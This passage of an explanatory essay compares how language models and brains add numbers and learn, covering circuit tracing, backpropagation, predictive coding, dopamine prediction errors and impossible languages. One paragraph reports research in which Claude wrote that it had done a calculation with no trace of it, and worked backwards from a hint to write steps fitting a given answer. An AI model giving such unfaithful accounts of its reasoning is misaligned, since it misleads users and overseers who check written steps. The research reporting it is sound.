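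The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head moved it. The resulting diagrams are too large to read in full. Cutting one down typically removes nine-tenths of its parts and reduces the amount of behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. They chose their published examples from these successes. The two paths are therefore well supported as part of how the model adds 36 and 59, but the model may do other things as well. The 96% figure for the circuit in Llama 3-8B is consistent with this because it measures how well a selection of components reproduces the model's answers, and some of these components are whole layers whose workings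 still need explaining.

These findings all concern sums that a model answers without writing out steps, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Larger and newer models may add differently, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge. Models that reason in writing can also set out the school method line by line, including the carried 1, which later steps can then use. A researcher could change that 1 to a 0 and see whether the answer drops by ten. If it did, the model would share that step with the pupil, even if it still found each digit with clocks or rules.

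A model does not always use the steps it writes down. When Anthropic traced Claude's written solution to a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, it found features for the square root of 64, so the model had taken the step it described. When the problem involved the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Checking written steps is slow because, in 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced steps for a prompt of tens of words, and a model that reasons in writing can produce thousands of words.

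## Whether machines learn as brains do

People wrote the learning rule that produced the clocks, rules and estimates language models use for addition, but not those methods themselves. If brains changed their connections by a similar rule, that would be one reason to expect similar mechanisms in brains and trained models.

### Backpropagation with four weights

Gradient descent requires a slope for every weight. In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the weights that come after it. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to find the slopes in such a network, starts at the output and works back one layer at a time.

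Suppose an input of 1 reaches two units, A and B, through weights of 2 and 1, so A's activation is 2 and B's is 1. They feed an output unit through weights of 3 and −1. The output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, but it should be 4, so the squared error is 1. If the output rose a little, the squared error would rise 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 times as fast. Backpropagation gets all four slopes from that 2:

| Weight | Slope | Before | After a step of 0.01 |
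|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 2 × A's activation = 4 | 3 | 2.96 |
| B to output | 2 × B's activation = 2 | −1 | −1.02 |
| Input to A | 2 × 3 × the input = 6 | 2 | 1.94 |
| Input to B | 2 × (−1) × the input = −2 | 1 | 1.02 |

With the new weights, the output is about 4.70 and the squared error has fallen to 0.49. The 3 and −1 in the last two rows are the weights from A and B to the output. The rule requires these weights to determine that A's activation should go down and B's up.

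### Why neuroscientists doubted that brains could do this

A computer can look up the 3 whenever it needs it. In a brain, the connections from the input to A and from A to the output are separate synapses, and signals generally cross a synapse in only one direction. To use backpropagation, the brain would need a second set of connections to carry errors backwards. Each would have to match the strength of its forward counterpart, even as learning changed both. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) calls this the weight transport problem and reports that biological evidence does not support such precise symmetry.

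Backpropagation also runs in separate phases. The network processes an input, then sends errors back, then changes its weights. A tennis player who misses a shot, by contrast, keeps seeing the court while the brain works out what went wrong. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that neurons send spikes, which are either there or not and so have no well-defined slope for backpropagation to use.

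The neuroscientist James Fodor wrote in *Neural networks don’t work like the human brain because they ‘learn’ differently* (The Next Web, 2022) that the brain cannot implement backpropagation, because the external signals it requires do not exist. Later work has made that position harder to defend but has not shown that brains use backpropagation.

### Learning without a copy of the forward weights

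*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* showed in 2016 that the backward connections need not match the forward ones. Its method, *feedback alignment*, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If these weights are both 1 in the example above, instead of 3 and −1, the weight from the input to A falls to 1.98 and the weight to B falls to 0.98, although the weight to B should have risen. But A affects the output three times as strongly as B, so the output still improves to 4.86, and the squared error falls to 0.74.

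The random weights in feedback alignment only have to push in roughly the right direction on average. In shallow networks the forward weights gradually line up with them, which improves the corrections. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, feedback alignment gets worse as networks get deeper. *Local processors*, a 2026 article on the branches of neurons, says that the method has yet to match backpropagation at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard dataset, or at large-scale language modelling.

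In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the units settle on the activations that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Each weight then changes according to the activity and error of the two units it connects. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that this is a different principle from backpropagation. Under this principle, which they call *prospective configuration*, the network first finds the activity it should have had and then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time.

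"Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation" gives the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight of the river activates one inner unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all three weights are 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the inner unit to the sound, but it also lowers the weight from the river to the inner unit, which weakens the prediction of the smell.

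Under prospective configuration, the inner unit first settles at 0.67, a compromise between the river, the silence and the salmon. At that level it predicts too little salmon, so learning strengthens the connection to the smell and makes up for most of the damage:

| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 |
| What happened | 0 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
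| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Prospective configuration corrects the sound more slowly here, but loses much less of the smell for the same amount of correction. In Song and colleagues' simulations, it also learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, as they presumably must in an animal, and it forgot less of an old task while learning a new one.

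Prospective configuration also reproduced some results from experiments with people. In one, participants chose between two options, only one of which was likely to pay at any time. Brain scans suggested that after a choice paid nothing, participants expected more from the other option. A small network reproduced this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation. This is evidence about what people learn from a disappointment, but the scans could not show whether activity settled before any synapse changed, which is what distinguishes the theory.

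Predictive coding does not fully avoid the weight transport problem, because it also needs matching forward and backward weights. Song and colleagues note that both sets change by the same amount, so they stay matched if they start that way, and may come to match if old values decay.

Until recently, predictive coding networks had worked only on small problems. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer one on full-size ImageNet photographs. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Their method pushes the output slightly towards the right answer, then slightly away from it, and compares the two states the network settles into. Comparing two states is hard to justify as a description of the brain,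 but a version that needs only one was also competitive.

This result supports backpropagation as a theory of the brain more than it supports prospective configuration. The experiment shows that units settling together can produce nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation, and the match gets closer as the push gets smaller.

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortex with separate neurons for predictions and errors, and connections modelled on a macaque's visual areas. Their model approximates backpropagation without separate phases. They consider backpropagation a serious candidate for how brains learn, partly because researchers have found neurons in several species that respond to a mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. A simulation can show that a brain could learn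 this way, but recordings are needed to establish whether it does.

### Teaching signals in single neurons

Backpropagation gives every unit its own correction. In the brain, chemicals such as dopamine reach large groups of neurons at once, so those neurons receive the same signal whether they helped or hindered. Researchers could not easily look for individual corrections in the brain because they did not know which way each neuron should change.

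In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by deciding themselves how certain neurons would affect the outcome of a task. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in each of six mice and connected them to a display. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. The researchers then compared the signal near each neuron's cell body with the signal in its dendrites, the branches that receive input.

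When the pattern moved closer to the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively quiet. When it moved away, this reversed. A single signal for all neurons would have affected both groups alike. The researchers then activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, which removed the difference between the groups and disrupted the animals' learning. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that this was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

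The signals differ from those of textbook backpropagation in that they followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they guide activity in the moment. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a 2026 study, found that dendrites were especially active just after an animal corrected a lick, which is too late to cause the correction but would suit a learning signal.

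Brains therefore seem to have one important ingredient of backpropagation, but nobody has shown that they calculate the signals by passing errors back through layer after layer, the step that gives the method its name.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The best example of machines learning as brains do involves a simpler rule, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces to animal experiments. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin found that rats which had already learned that one signal predicts an outcome learned almost nothing about a second signal added to it, because the outcome no longer surprised them. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in which learning depends on the gap between what an animal expects and what it gets.

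In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the formula from whole trials to successive moments. In *temporal-difference learning*, a system predicts the value of each moment, meaning the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. It learns from this error:

error = reward now + γ × value now − value a moment ago

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The system then moves the earlier prediction part of the way towards the new information. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, juice worth 10 always follows a moment later, and γ is 0.9. At first the light has no value, so the juice produces an error of 10. If the system corrects a fifth of each error, the light's value rises to 2, then to 3.6, and eventually to about 10. From then on the errors look quite different:

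| Event | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before any learning | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 10 |
| Light, after learning | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| Juice, after learning | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | 0 |
| No juice after the light | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired in this pattern. These neurons fired more for unexpected rewards and for signals that predicted a reward, did not change their firing for rewards the animal fully expected, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. In a later experiment like Kamin's, researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons to create an artificial error, and the rats did learn about the second signal.

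Sutton and Barto had based their rule on animal behavior, so it resembled animal learning in some ways by design. But they had not copied dopamine neurons, so it was still surprising that single cells followed the formula so closely.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found evidence that a circuit in mice carries out the subtraction. Before the mice had learned anything, the researchers used seven patterns of light to activate neurons that send signals towards the dopamine cells. Dopamine rose when the activity started, fell when it stopped, and stayed slightly below normal while it held steady. The formula gives the same result. For example, a steady value of 10 produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Because this match is in a step of the procedure, it is much closer than a match in behaviour to what Pylyshyn meant by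 strong equivalence.

### Ten times fewer trials

The main recent challenge concerns how much an animal learns from each error. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water was coming. Mice needed an average of 94 pairings before they licked in anticipation when the pairings were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training, so nine out of ten pairings in the first group seemed to add nothing. With the longer gap, the dopamine response to the tone also developed in about a tenth as many pairings.

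The usual versions of temporal-difference learning do not predict this. In them, the share of each error that the system corrects is a setting, so more pairings in the same time should produce more learning. Burke and colleagues tried making that share proportional to the time between rewards, which helped, but the model still took longer to learn when the pairings were further apart. They also ruled out some simpler explanations. For example, mice that got only six pairings a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly. The relationship did not hold at the longest gap they tried, an hour, where mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

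Burke and colleagues favour a model that learns by looking back from each reward to what came before it. Suppose a tone has sounded 20 times and there have been 10 rewards, each just after a tone, so a tone preceded 100% of the rewards. To predict how likely the next tone is to bring a reward, the model multiplies that 100% by the ratio of rewards to tones, 10/20, and gets 50%. Because the model updates the link from rewards back to tones only when a reward arrives, each reward has to count for more when rewards are rare.

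Other researchers still defend forward prediction. One group found that surprise rewards weaken an association more than rewards that follow a different signal, and took this as evidence against the backward model. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat different signals for the same reward as alike. Dudhabhate and Costa list further problems for the standard theory, including evidence that dopamine supports learning even without a reward. They think the field may greatly revise the theory or abandon it.

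The finding about spacing does not refute the finding about subtraction, because a brain and a program might compute the same kind of error and then use it differently. Even from a perfect match, we would learn little about language models, because their initial training uses errors in predicting text and involves no rewards.

### How much a child hears

A person learns language from about 100 million words, which would take about 15 months to read without a break at 150 words a minute. A language model learns from 30 trillion words, which would take about 380,000 years to read at the same pace.

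James Fodor concluded from a similar calculation about GPT-3, an older model, that people cannot learn the way AI does. Children do learn much more from each word. But a model may not need trillions of words just to learn a language, because developers also want it to know law, chemistry and programming. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries have done well on standard grammar tests. However, unlike children, many of these models go through the same text many times.

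Children also get much more information along with the words they hear. Someone who says "banana" to a toddler is often holding one, and the toddler can reach for it, try the word and see how people react. A text model gets only the surrounding words. The "right answer" a language model learns from is just the next word of the text, which a listening child also gets to hear. Language models are therefore a poor fit for Fodor's other argument, that networks learn from labelled right answers while people mostly do not.

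Children do not start from random connections, because evolution has shaped their brains. Some of what a model has to learn from text may therefore be in place at birth. Researchers have long disputed how much of this is specific to language, and they now also use language models to study the question.

### Impossible languages

Many linguists hold that children can learn only certain kinds of grammar. No known language, for instance, makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word. That rule would turn "The dog on the mat is hungry" into "The dog on not the mat is hungry". Linguists call languages with rules like this *impossible languages*. Some critics argue that if language models learned them as easily as English, the models would be too unlike people to reveal anything about human language.

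In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training models on altered versions of English. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bowers and Mitchell wrote that only two of the altered languages were harder to learn than English, and that the study concluded that models need no built-in leanings towards language. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in the study, reply that both claims are wrong. They say that all the impossible versions were harder, and that the study attributed this to *inductive biases*, tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others.

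One of these biases favours languages in which words that depend on each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property, and Futrell and Mahowald point out that the bias could be useful for many tasks besides language. A system can therefore favour human-like languages without starting with any rules of grammar. The bias makes impossible languages harder to learn, but models can still learn them to some extent.

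The same may be true of people. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Futrell and Mahowald take this as a reason not to hold models to a higher standard than people. In the study's brain scans, however, activity in Broca's area increased as people learned the real rules but not the invented ones. Participants may have treated the invented rules as a puzzle and learned them by a different process, despite scoring about as well.

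It is more useful to ask which languages models have trouble learning than whether they pass or fail a test, which is how the dispute began. If models and children had trouble with the same languages, their learning would have something in common, even with entirely different learning rules.

### When learning is over

People and AI could learn differently and still think alike, although Fodor inferred from the differences in learning that they also think differently. Two students can learn long division in different ways, one from a teacher and the other from worked examples, and end up following the same steps. Networks that learn in different ways can also end up working in the same way. Song and colleagues note that a predictive coding network and an ordinary one make the same predictions if their weights match. Once trained, Kerjan and colleagues' network processes a photograph in a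 single pass from input to output, as an ordinary network does.

The learning rule still affects which weights a network ends up with. After its silent morning at the river, the bear that learns by backpropagation expects less salmon than the other bear does. More training can remove that difference, but an animal has to act in the meantime. A shared learning rule would not guarantee a shared mechanism, since separate training runs of AlphaZero used the same rule and came to prefer different replies to the same opening. Researchers have to examine the finished systems themselves to find out whether they work alike.

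People, however, never finish learning, because working on a problem changes their synapses. Richardson and colleagues count such lasting change towards process equivalence. Most deployed language models do not change their weights through use. A model can adapt to what a user tells it, but it loses what it picked up when the conversation ends unless someone stores it as text or uses it in further training.

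Current models do differ from people in this way, but the difference is in what remains after thinking. People with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and solve a problem while forming almost no lasting memories of either, and few people would conclude from this that they think by a different kind of process.
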